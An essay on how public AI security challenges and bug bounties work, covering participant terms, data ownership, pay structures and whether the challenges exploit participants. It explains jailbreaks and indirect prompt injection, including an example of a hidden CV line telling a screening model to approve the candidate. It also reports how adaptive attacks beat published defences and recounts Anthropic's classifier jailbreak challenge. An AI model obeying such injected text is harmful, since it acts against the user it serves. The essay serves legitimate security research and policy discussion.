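# Terms, ownership and anonymity in crowdsourced AI security challenges and bug bounties

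## How public AI security challenges and bug bounties work

AI companies, security firms and government institutes invite the public to attack AI systems through challenges or bug bounties. Challenges are time-limited events in which people try, for prizes, ranking or interest, to make a system misbehave. Bug bounties are offers to pay for each valid report of a flaw. The practice comes from software security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report weaknesses in their code. About 15,000 people belong to the community on the Arena, a website where the Pittsburgh security firm Gray Swan runs challenges, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Every participant accepts written terms that settle who gets paid, who owns the attacks, who may reuse or publish them, and whether their author can stay unnamed.

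### The attacks

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also counts searching for unforeseen or undesirable behaviour as red teaming, so red-teamers do more than look for ways to break in.

Developers train and configure their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a scam. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. A jailbreak that works across many requests, rather than just one, is called universal.

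In a prompt injection, an attacker's text makes an AI system follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The attack is possible because an AI application usually joins its developer's instructions and outside material into one text before the model processes it. A prompt injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the system will read later, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an instruction. This harms the recruiter, who may never notice. The danger is greater with agents, AI systems that use tools to act for someone, because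 they can send emails, delete files or spend money.

### Why sponsors ask the public

The sponsor, meaning the organisation that pays for a challenge or bounty, is often the developer of the system under test. Paying people to attack the system can reveal weaknesses that a cheaper test with known attacks would miss, because a defence can do very well against a fixed list and badly against a person who studies the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their inventors' own tests. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences rely on marking or repeating the trusted part of the text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark got past these two as rarely as 1% of the time, while an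 automated search tuned to the defences got past them more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they were given, including all those where the fixed attack had failed.

Strictly, this is an argument for adaptive attackers in general, since some of the attackers were programs. Nasr and colleagues still judged people the most effective source of tailored attacks in 2025, though expensive to employ in large numbers. (Two of the authors belong to HackAPrompt, which organises red-teaming competitions.) *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly argues that security tests have to keep changing because real adversaries do, and that competitions help tests keep up.

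An open call also reaches people no recruiter would have thought of. Kahn reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Such people matter a good deal because success in these events is very uneven. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a Gray Swan competition with 464 participants.

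### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Flaws in AI systems fit poorly into the routine for handling ordinary software bugs. When someone reports a mistake in code, an engineer reproduces it and writes a patch, and once users have installed the patch, the report is of little use to an attacker.

The whole finding is often a short text, so anyone who reads a report containing it can try the attack.

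The same text may also work on one try and fail on the next, since a model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack works on 5% of tries and the tries are independent, someone who makes 50 of them has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Success also rose with repeated tries in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) replayed attacks that they had selected from a public challenge. With one query per forbidden behaviour, the models produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten queries most models produced nearly all of them. Bug bounty rules are a poor fit for attacks that work only some of the time. Meta, for example, excludes AI flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced", according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which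 examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors.

Many attacks also transfer, meaning that an attack made for one model succeeds on another. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, though they caution that participants who saw a trick succeed on one model could adapt it for the next, which may inflate the figures. According to CAISI, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attack that one sponsor paid to find can therefore also reveal a weakness in competitors' products, but nobody is responsible for telling those competitors. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that recipients of a report do not pass it on by default, so a finder who wants every affected developer to know must report to each separately.

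Some reported flaws may have no complete fix. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a website form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping data and commands separate. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule prompt injection out. Some companies say something similar in their bounty policies. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI on AI issues that "cannot be fixed directly" and Google on jailbreaks whose full mitigation "may be completely infeasible". In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* raised the possibility of paying bounties even for flaws with no ready fix, since users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits.

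Piao and colleagues set out the view that these differences do not call for separate rules, because a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. Vendors seem to lean towards this view when the damage is familiar. Where their policies stated a position on AI flaws defined by a breached security goal, such as access to another customer's data, 91% of the mentions put the flaws in scope. Only three of the eleven mentions of jailbreaks put them in scope. The counts are small, but they suggest that someone with a new jailbreak will often be unable to submit it to an ordinary bug bounty and will have to look for a challenge or a special programme.

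### Four arrangements

An unpaid public game is open to almost anyone who accepts the terms. Players get practice, entertainment and perhaps a place in a ranking. Gray Swan invites visitors to try long-running challenges in their free time, although some of its older challenges still award prizes. The platform (the organisation that runs the event and collects submissions) keeps the attack texts, which may be just as useful to it as texts it has paid for.

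A prize competition is also open to the public, but it has a closing date and a fixed prize fund. It pays entrants for outdoing each other, with the most successful attacks, the fastest attacks or the first attack against a given model. Gray Swan's autumn 2026 competition, IPI Black, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The results usually become a dataset, which may be public or private. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents a published dataset of 208,095 distinct attack texts from Microsoft's competition against a simulated email assistant. Gray Swan and UK AISI planned to keep the leaderboard built from their 2025 challenge private, partly to prevent misuse.

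A standing bug bounty has no closing date and no ranking. It pays for each valid report, usually more for more severe flaws, and the report goes to the company whose product has the flaw. OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 40% of AI vendors ran a bug bounty and another 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports but does not pay for them.

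A private programme admits only people the organiser has vetted. It may pay for a specific result or for the testing work, and it generally keeps findings confidential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* sets the terms for one example, a bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology. Gray Swan also has private arenas, where vetted participants sometimes work on models without their usual safeguards.

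Public and private security testing overlap. Ten of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied ran invitation-only bug bounties, and Gray Swan invites strong performers from its public Arena into paid testing work.

### The parties and what they want

Participants join for money, out of interest, and increasingly to advance their careers. Gray Swan promises that *Proving Ground*, its weekly series of exercises, gives participants a "verified track record" that helps them get hired. The company also offered the top ten participants in its 2025 challenge fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, according to the rules in *Agent Red Teaming*.

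The platform needs skilled attackers who keep coming back, because they are what it offers AI companies. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the Arena's community "definitely would be shrinking" without a lot of work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

Sponsors want to learn of weaknesses before criminals do, and most also state a public purpose. Reflection AI says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it co-sponsored IPI Black to support the safety ecosystem and improve future models and safeguards. Microsoft says in *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) that it expects the data to help it "and others" test defences and build better ones.

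The later users of the data are developers, researchers and government institutes that may never have dealt with the participants. CAISI, for example, planned to use data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, including participants' attack strategies, to improve its own security measurements.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. UK AISI helped sponsor the 2025 challenge, coordinated the judging with its US counterpart, and co-authored the resulting paper. The word "sponsor" can mislead, because in the Arena's general terms it means Gray Swan, even though AI companies put up much of the prize money.

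### The path of a submission

Marta, an invented participant, is a translator who enters a prize competition on indirect prompt injection. The procedure below follows the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the legal terms come from several organisers' published rules.

Marta signs up under a pseudonym, a lasting public name with no public link to her legal identity. An anonymous person would have no lasting name. Rules on identity apply from sign-up. Gray Swan admits only adults to the Arena and prohibits participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. For an event linked to a hacker conference, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* asks for accurate account details, including country. The platform may therefore know things about Marta that the leaderboard does not show.

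She then accepts the rules, perhaps without signing anything. Under Microsoft's contest rules, entering is enough to bind the entrant. Accepting the rules gives her permission to attack, but only within the limits they set. They may include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within those limits, and not to suspend their accounts. In a private programme, Marta might also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to reveal specified information, before she sees the model.

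Her task is to plant text in an email that makes an agent do something harmful without its user noticing. The platform disguises the models' names, so she does not know whose product she is attacking. Her first eleven attempts fail. The twelfth works, and she asks for it to be judged, which makes it a submission. In the real competition, participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them. The judges accepted 8,648, about one for every 31 attempts.

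The rule on ownership typically takes effect when the entrant submits the text. A licence lets someone else use a work that its author still owns, while an assignment transfers ownership, so the author then needs permission to use the work. A licence alone can grant broad rights. Google's *Participating in Hackathons*, a template for programming contests in general, lets entrants keep their rights but gives the organiser and its partner companies permission to use, modify and publish the work forever, without payment, and the entrant cannot withdraw that permission. Whether a clause like this would also cover Marta's eleven failures depends on its wording.

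Judging determines whether a participant is owed any money. One automated check tests whether the agent took the harmful action. Another scores the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and each score must exceed 7. In the 2025 challenge, participants could appeal to human experts. Organisers often reserve the final decision for themselves, and the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, also lets the organiser change the judging criteria at any time without notice.

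Marta's attack passes and earns her a small share of the prize pool, which was $40,000 in the real competition. Her pseudonym now protects her identity less, because whoever sends the money will normally need her legal name and bank details. Gray Swan makes winners responsible for paying any tax and for making sure they can legally accept the prize.

Organisers store the submitted text. In the real competition, they removed duplicates and selected up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, which gave them a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. They released the data in tiers. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. UK AISI and CAISI were to receive everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, Qwen. None of those 95 attacks had worked on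 a closed model.

The organisers also offer to test other models against the full benchmark on request, so Marta's twelfth version could be used against systems that did not exist when she wrote it. If a company wants to reuse it commercially, meaning to build, train or sell a product or service with it, the terms she accepted at sign-up will determine whether anyone has to ask her. Those terms also determine whether she may post the text herself.

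## When does a challenge exploit its participants?

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited the public to break a new defence. The defence used classifiers, separate programs that check what a user sends and what the model answers, and block text that could help someone make a weapon. The challenge, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had eight levels, each with one forbidden question about chemical weapons. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all eight. It wanted the data to make the defence more robust before using it in its products, and at first it offered participants no money.

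One of the people who tried was Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a reputation for breaking every leading model. Pliny described the attempt ten months later in the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). About four levels in, the interface stopped showing new questions. Pliny resubmitted an old answer, and the automated judge kept accepting it until the closing message appeared. Anthropic then announced that it had fixed a fault in the interface and that its servers showed no winner yet. It invited people to keep trying, but Pliny was back at the first level.

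Pliny saw little reason to start again, and asked publicly what participants stood to gain and whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free". Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, argued back. As the podcast's host remembered it, Leike wanted the same jailbreak to work on all eight levels. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* had reported that condition on launch day, though to the host it felt like moving the goalposts. Pliny's stronger objection was that "one jailbreak" is hard to define when the questions change and the attack runs over several messages. Anthropic itself eventually classed one of the successful entries as "borderline-universal".

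On 5 February Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not say why it added the money, so it is unclear how much the complaint influenced the decision. Pliny had expected a bounty to follow the complaint, but still refused to take part unless Anthropic opened the data, which, by Pliny's account, stayed closed.

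The defence held for five days. On 9 February Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels, though without a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the time the challenge closed the next day, four entrants had passed all eight. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, won the $20,000 prize, and Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000 prize. Anthropic decided to pay the other two, Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana, as well, for a total of $55,000. It counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, and estimated the work at 3,700 hours.

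Dividing $55,000 by 3,700 hours gives $14.86 an hour. With only the prizes announced on 5 February, the figure would have been $8.11, and under the terms at launch it would have been zero. Nobody earned the average, since four entrants won all the money and the other 335 got nothing.

### The charge as an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Sometimes the victim ends up worse off than before, as in slavery. But some deals leave both sides better off and still seem exploitative, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer calls mutually beneficial exploitation. For example, a hiker lost in the desert might pay a passer-by $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is much better off than if nobody had come along, but worse off than if the seller had asked a fair price. This is the kind of exploitation that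 matters for challenges, because people enter them voluntarily and usually get something out of them.

Pliny's complaint was brief. Spelled out as an argument about challenges in general, it might run like this:

1. Participants create something valuable for the organiser.
2. They receive less than a fair share of that value.
3. The organiser can give them so little because it has an advantage over them.
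4. Using such an advantage is wrong, even when the participants consent and gain.

If all four claims are true of a challenge, its organiser wrongs the participants. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson would also require that the organiser believe its gains wrong the participants, or be negligent in not believing it. An organiser that has already faced a public complaint can hardly claim that it never considered whether its gains wrong them.

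### Who gains from the work

Participants create value. Anthropic thanked its participants for "invaluable data", and *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, written by the challenge platform HackerOne, credits them with showing Anthropic which parts of its defences to re-examine.

The losing participants also contributed, because their failed attempts are evidence that the defence works. A challenge on the organiser's own website leaves a record of every failed attempt, whereas a company usually doesn't hear from someone who searches its ordinary software for a bug and finds nothing. Anthropic could report that its system had held for five days only because many skilled people had tried and failed to break it during that time.

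A stronger objection is that the value goes to the public. If a defence against chemical weapons improves, everyone is safer, and the participants look more like volunteers than unpaid staff. The objection has some merit, though Anthropic also meant to use the defence in products it sells. A benefit to the public doesn't show that the people who provided it got a fair deal. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of medical interns who work long hours for low pay. The interns may still have a complaint even if patients may gain from this as much as hospitals do.

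The public benefit changes what participants can reasonably ask for. Someone who gave up a weekend to make AI safer has good reason to want the results shared with others who work on AI safety, and may not care much about a fee.

### What a fair share would be

A deal can be fair without splitting the gain equally. Suppose the owner of an old television would sell it for $50 and a buyer would pay up to $100. At a price of $75, each gains $25. But if the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the gain from her deal and the seller gets about 0.1%. A rule that every fair deal splits the gain equally would wrongly imply that she is exploiting the seller.

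A participant's enjoyment can't settle whether a challenge's terms are fair. The hiker gains enormously from her bottle of water, and the price is still unfair. This weakens a common defence of unpaid challenges, that play is its own reward. People do enjoy attacking models, and John V, who leads the hacker collective BT6 with Pliny, said on the podcast that the conversations among its members were "payment enough". Enjoyment is still relevant because someone who plays for fun, unlike the hiker, can stop at any time.

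By Wertheimer's own test, as Kuyumcuoğlu summarizes it in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, a deal is unfair if the two sides divide the gain differently from how they would have in a hypothetical competitive market. In that market, neither side is under undue pressure or knows much more than the other.

It is hard to put a market price on a jailbreak of a demonstration that ran for a week, because Anthropic was the only obvious legitimate buyer. One useful comparison is Anthropic's bug bounty on an earlier version of the defence, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In that programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and nobody found one. Against that price, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak looks reasonable, but offering nothing for the first two days looks low. Anthropic might answer that a short public demonstration differs from a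 two-month programme. Still, it came up with $30,000 within two days and another $25,000 after the close, which suggests that it based the original price more on what people would accept than on what it could afford.

Setting a fair price for the hours that end in failure is harder. Even in a perfectly competitive market, people who would happily take part for nothing lower the price for everyone, so very low pay might pass Wertheimer's test. The philosopher Ruth Sample considers the test too conservative, and holds that a fair deal must also respect the other person's basic needs. Her requirement suits a job better than a one-week contest. The sponsor of a single challenge doesn't owe participants a living, much as a customer who buys one apple doesn't owe the seller one.

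### Where the organiser's advantage comes from

The organiser doesn't obviously have any advantage over participants. A participant who dislikes the terms can close the browser, as Pliny did, and lose only the chance of a prize.

This answer is right for a well-known hacker with other work, and perhaps only for such a hacker. But the organiser controls access to the system under test, and people who care about the newest systems will put up with a lot to get that access. John V said that when a company's contract forbids BT6 to talk about its work, the hackers ask the company to publish the data. The company then loses interest in hiring them, and they give way because they want to test the system: "We're open source up until we can't be." If sought-after specialists accept secrecy to get access, an unknown entrant among hundreds has little hope of negotiating anything.

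Some people also need the money. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, published by the research institute Data & Society in 2022, is the fullest labour critique of bug bounties. It covers the history of bounty programmes and the platforms that now run most of them, and draws on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, which hosted a launch event. Ellis and Stevens describe bounty hunting as piecework. Hackers are paid per bug, on terms that vary greatly between companies, and lack the job security and access that a company's own security staff have. Ellis and Stevens worry more that badly designed programmes let companies keep releasing faulty software and rely on "a global pool of insecure workers" to find the faults.

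Interviews like these are good evidence of how the work is organised, but weaker evidence of how common each complaint is. They also concern bug bounties, which some people try to make a living from, more than one-off AI challenges. But other accounts raise similar complaints. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs* reports that most bounties are closer to $200 than to $2,000, and that most hunters are younger people in countries with a low cost of living. Katie Moussouris, a former chief policy officer of HackerOne, told the magazine that the industry has exploitative labour practices. *The platformization of cybersecurity* lists *Bounty Everything* among several works that describe platforms as turning hackers into gig workers.

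A sponsor might reply that it didn't make these people poor, but philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Hillel Steiner thinks low pay is exploitative only if the worker accepts it because of an earlier injustice. Robert Goodin thinks it is wrong to press an advantage over vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable. Goodin's view seems to fit better here, because a sponsor that sets low bounties knowing that poor hackers will accept them makes the same choice whatever caused their poverty.

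### If everyone gains

The hardest objection is to the last step of the argument. Anthropic had no duty to hold a public challenge. Without one, nobody would have blamed it, and the participants would have had no entertainment, practice or prizes. If offering people nothing would have been fine, how can it be wrong to offer them something they want?

This objection rests on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim. According to this claim, if one party has a right not to deal with another at all, then a deal between them can't be morally worse than no deal, as long as it benefits both, both consent to it, and it harms no outsider. Wertheimer discussed the claim, and Matt Zwolinski has used it to defend sweatshops and steep prices after disasters.

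Most writers on exploitation doubt this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The obvious reply is that the organiser could have held the same challenge on better terms. That reply leaves a puzzle, because the organiser could then avoid all blame by cancelling the challenge, which would leave the participants worse off. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* suggests that people should sometimes allow a wrong because allowing it does more good than preventing it would. So someone can criticise an unpaid challenge and press for better terms without wanting it banned.

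*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that the weaker party's consent is valid in many standard examples of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, many of these deals are not wrong. Whether this defends the organisers of a challenge depends largely on what participants knew when they agreed. A person who doesn't know that the organiser will train a product on their attacks hasn't clearly consented to it.

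The nonworseness claim also covers only deals that harm no third party. Unpaid work may harm people who do the same work for a living, as a group of security researchers argued in 2009.

### "No More Free Bugs"

In March 2009, while Charlie Miller was speaking at the hacker conference CanSecWest, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign that read "No more free bugs", according to SC Media's *Software bug researchers hunt green*. Until then, researchers had mostly given their findings to software companies for free. The three announced that they would stop doing so in most cases.

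They could point to market prices. The conference's hacking contest paid $5,000 per bug, and Miller estimated that one of that year's winning attacks, on Internet Explorer, would have sold for at least $50,000 elsewhere, according to Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*. Two security companies had programmes for buying bugs. Miller also pointed out that Apple already paid its own employees to do the same job, according to SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)*. Dai Zovi added that researchers who reported a bug risked a lawsuit or even prison, and that companies that relied on free reports were failing their paying customers by not spending money to find bugs themselves.

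Miller (2009) made the argument about harm to others in an email to a security mailing list, *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, writing that companies will never appreciate or reward the effort as long as people keep giving bugs away. The same could happen with AI challenges, since a company that can get thousands of hours of attacks from enthusiasts has less reason to pay professionals. But free play also creates some paid work, because Gray Swan recruits paid testers from among its best public players.

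Rutkowska (2009), another security researcher on the list, denied that the work was free, because researchers got recognition and consulting jobs in return. Rutkowska also doubted that withholding bugs would work, since companies had no incentive to pay for them, and suspected that one more bug in a common program wasn't worth much on the legal market. Outside the list, *Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) described a camp that thought researchers had a moral duty to hand over their findings for free.

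Miller (2009) replied to the worry about the public by saying that paying researchers would make the public safer, because more of them would look for and report bugs. Miller had no firm plan for getting companies to pay. In another message, Miller (2009) wondered what would happen if nobody reported a bug for a year, and suggested that the big companies contribute to a common fund for independent researchers.

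Companies did start paying, and by 2013 even Microsoft was offering up to $100,000 for some attacks. Brian Martin, a security specialist quoted in Wheeler (2013), called Microsoft the most notorious hold-out. It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. Payment did not end the complaints about fairness, since the piecework that Ellis and Stevens criticise is paid.

### Three participants

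Marta, the invented translator from the previous section, spends ten hours on an unpaid challenge because she enjoys it. The organiser benefits from her attacks, but it isn't exploiting her, because it has no real power over her. She has a job, knows what the organiser wants the attacks for, and can stop whenever she likes.

Whether a challenge exploits its participants depends on the bargain they were offered when they entered, not on whether they won. Suppose Daniel, a freelance security tester, spends sixty hours on a prize competition and wins nothing. If he had a fair idea of his odds and could afford to lose, he wasn't exploited, just as someone who loses a fair lottery isn't. In Anthropic's challenge, the average participant could have expected about $162 ($55,000 ÷ 339) for about eleven hours of work, and a skilled one presumably more.

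Daniel's case looks different if competitions are his main income and the organiser didn't disclose how many people were taking part. The organiser then gets sixty hours of useful data without paying for it, and Daniel carries all the risk, although he is less able to bear it. A modest fee for serious attempts that fail would move some of that risk to the organiser.

The third case is a free online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The security firm behind the game uses their messages to train a filter that it sells. Players get some fun and perhaps an education. Pliny praised Gandalf, a free game from the company Lakera, as the place where many people learned prompt injection.

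Paying these players would make little sense. Anthropic's $55,000 comes to about 18 cents for each of the 300,000 chat interactions, and at that rate a player who sent thirty messages would earn $5.50. But the firm owes its players a clear notice on the first screen that it will build a product from what they type. Players who read that and play anyway have little to complain about. If the firm mentions it only deep in the terms, many will think they are just solving a puzzle, and the firm will be profiting from their mistake.

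### Better pay and open results

Critics of challenges tend to ask for better pay and open results together, but a sponsor can provide one without the other. Within two days, Anthropic went from offering no prizes to offering $30,000, but Pliny still did not take part because the data was closed. Pliny valued challenges for what everyone could learn from them, and thought contributors deserved at least to see the results of their collective work. Pliny also lent the name to a HackAPrompt track on one condition, that the dataset be published.

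Publishing results prevents one company from keeping the data to itself, but it doesn't pay the participants, and it can make the "farming" easier because every other company can profit from the data too. Pliny's circle runs a Discord server where about 40,000 members discuss jailbreaks in the open. John V says that several AI security startups have scraped it to build their products. Those companies apparently get the members' work for free, as Anthropic did at first.

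Asking for both payment and publication may also mean getting less of each. A sponsor pays partly to learn about a weakness before its competitors and attackers do, so it will probably pay less for a finding that everyone can read. Pliny leaves some room for compromise, and would accept a delay before publication and let sponsors withhold data from hostile countries. Anthropic published its statistics and the general kinds of attack that had worked, but it had an obvious reason not to publish the attacks themselves, since the questions were about chemical weapons.

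## What participants are paid, and how prize rules divide the money

Five people tied for first place in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Each had broken the AI agents 924 times, but one won $9,262 in total and another $3,659 (Gray Swan, 2025). Since they were equal on the main measure, the gap came from the prize rules, and participants can't predict much about their own pay from the size of a prize fund alone.

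### Four ways to pay

Most bug bounties pay for each valid finding. A bug hunter may therefore earn nothing if the product has no flaws to find, and the sponsor may owe a large sum if it has many.

A first-finder prize, like the two Anthropic announced in February 2025, goes only to whoever succeeds first. Someone who succeeds an hour later gets nothing for the same work. Ordinary bounties carry some of the same risk, since they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw.

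With ranked prizes, the organiser pays the best performers after the event closes. The sponsor knows its exact costs before anyone enters. An entrant's pay depends on how well everyone else does, so a good week's work can earn nothing if enough other entrants do better.

Discretionary awards go to the submissions judges like best. At the hacker conference DEF CON 33, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for submissions that impressed its panel. Judges can reward an elegant idea that a count of successes would miss, but participants can't know beforehand what will impress the judges.

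Suppose Daniel, the freelance tester from the previous section, finds three flaws in a week, but someone else has already reported two of them. If the program pays $500 for every valid finding, he earns $1,500. If it pays only the first person to report each flaw, he earns $500. In a ranked contest with 40 prizes, he might come 41st and earn nothing. Under all three schemes, he does the work before he knows how much he will earn.

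### A model of a contest

A simple model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows what competition does to the value of a prize. Each of *n* entrants decides how much to spend, in time or money, on winning a single prize *V*. An entrant's chance of winning is their share of everyone's spending. If one entrant spends *x* and all of them together spend *S*, that entrant expects to gain

*V* · *x*/*S* − *x*.

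It pays to spend more until another dollar of effort adds only a dollar of expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*S* − *x*)/*S*² = 1. Equally able entrants all spend the same amount, so *S* = *nx*, and the condition becomes

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Each entrant wins with probability 1/*n*, and so expects *V*/*n* in prize money, or *V*/*n*² after subtracting the cost of the effort.

If two people compete for $1,000, each spends $250 and expects to keep $250. If ten people compete, each spends $90, for a total of $900, and expects to keep $10. With a large crowd, the organiser gets effort worth almost the whole prize and the entrants as a group gain almost nothing from the money, even though nobody cheats or misleads anyone.

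The Agent Red Teaming Challenge had a prize fund of $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of them successful. If 2,000 equally able people had competed for the fund as a single prize, each would have put in effort worth $85.86 and expected a net gain of four cents after subtracting that effort.

Real participants probably put in more effort than the model predicts. They averaged about 900 attempts each, which is 15 hours if an attempt takes one minute. The model's figure would fit only people who value their time at less than $6 an hour. Some were presumably playing for fun, which the model leaves out, and some may have overestimated their chances. An early announcement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, also promised five Apple laptops, with better odds for people who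 invited their friends, although in Tullock's model every friend who joins lowers the inviter's expected winnings.

### Where the $171,800 went

The fund averages about $86 per participant, or $2.77 per success, but Gray Swan paid only 161 people. They received $1,067 on average, and more than nine in ten participants received nothing. The top ten in the final ranking won $53,712 in total, 31% of the money.

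The prize rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the fund into five parts. New targets appeared in four waves, most of them a week long.

| Part of the fund | Total | Who could win it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by number of successes | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of the first two waves, the top 60 in the third, and the top 100 overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to their successes |
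| First to break a model | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to achieve all of a wave's goals on a given model |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that a model refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

For the rankings, a participant could score only once for each harmful behaviour on each model. The challenge had 44 behaviours and 22 models, two of which arrived late. The five leaders each scored 924, which is exactly 44 × 21, so they may have scored on every combination available to them. Speed decided their order, but the order made little difference to their earnings. First place in the final ranking paid $2,000 and fifth place $1,000. The person who earned the most came fourth, which paid $1,250 of their $9,262 total, and the rest came from other parts of the fund.

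Shared pools resemble payment per finding, except that each success reduces the value of all the others, whereas a bounty hunter's $500 stays $500 when someone else finds another flaw. Gray Swan gave the example of 3,000 successes sharing $15,000, which makes each worth $5. If there were 10,000, each would be worth $1.50. Participants therefore bear the risk of a high number of successes, which the sponsor would bear under an ordinary bounty, and they can earn less than expected even if they do as well as they had hoped.

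Gray Swan also paid only people who had earned at least $100 across all categories, and carried smaller amounts over to future competitions. Someone who earned the average of $86 would therefore have received no cash unless they won more in a later competition. A minimum is reasonable when each international payment costs money and requires paperwork, but this one also gives people with small winnings a reason to return to the platform.

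### One big prize or many

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela modelled a contest in which entrants know their own ability but not their rivals', and losers recover none of their effort. The organiser wants to get as much total effort as possible from a fixed prize fund. If each extra unit of effort is no harder for an entrant than the one before, the organiser should give the whole fund to the winner. A second prize encourages weaker entrants, but it also gives the strongest less reason to try to come first, and total effort falls on balance.

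Splitting the prize money can greatly reduce entrants' effort. In one example, three entrants are each equally likely to have any ability between zero and some maximum, and someone with half the ability needs twice as much money to compensate for the same effort. One unit of effort is the amount for which $1 would just compensate an entrant of maximum ability. A single $1,000 prize then draws an average of 500 units in total from the three entrants, while prizes of $600 and $400 draw only 300.

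Several prizes can work better than one when effort gets harder the longer it goes on. Red teaming seems closer to this case, since it may stop being fun after several evenings. Besides total effort, sponsors want different kinds of attack, and they want some of the losers to come back next time. A single prize would serve neither of these two aims very well.

Organisers also have to decide how many people to admit. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani compared larger and smaller contests using data from 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete on the same problem. With more rivals, people tried less hard, much as Tullock's model predicts, but somebody was also more likely to find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort outweighed this benefit when it was fairly clear how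 to solve the problem, but adding competitors improved the best results when it was very uncertain which approach would work.

Sponsors have good reason to let everyone in, because breaking a well-defended model is a very uncertain problem. But open entry benefits the sponsor while lowering each entrant's chance of being paid. Organisers could at least show a running count of participants, so that people like Daniel can judge their odds before they spend sixty hours.

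### Successes of unequal value

The $40,000 fund in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, averages $86 for each of the 464 participants and $4.63 for each successful attack.

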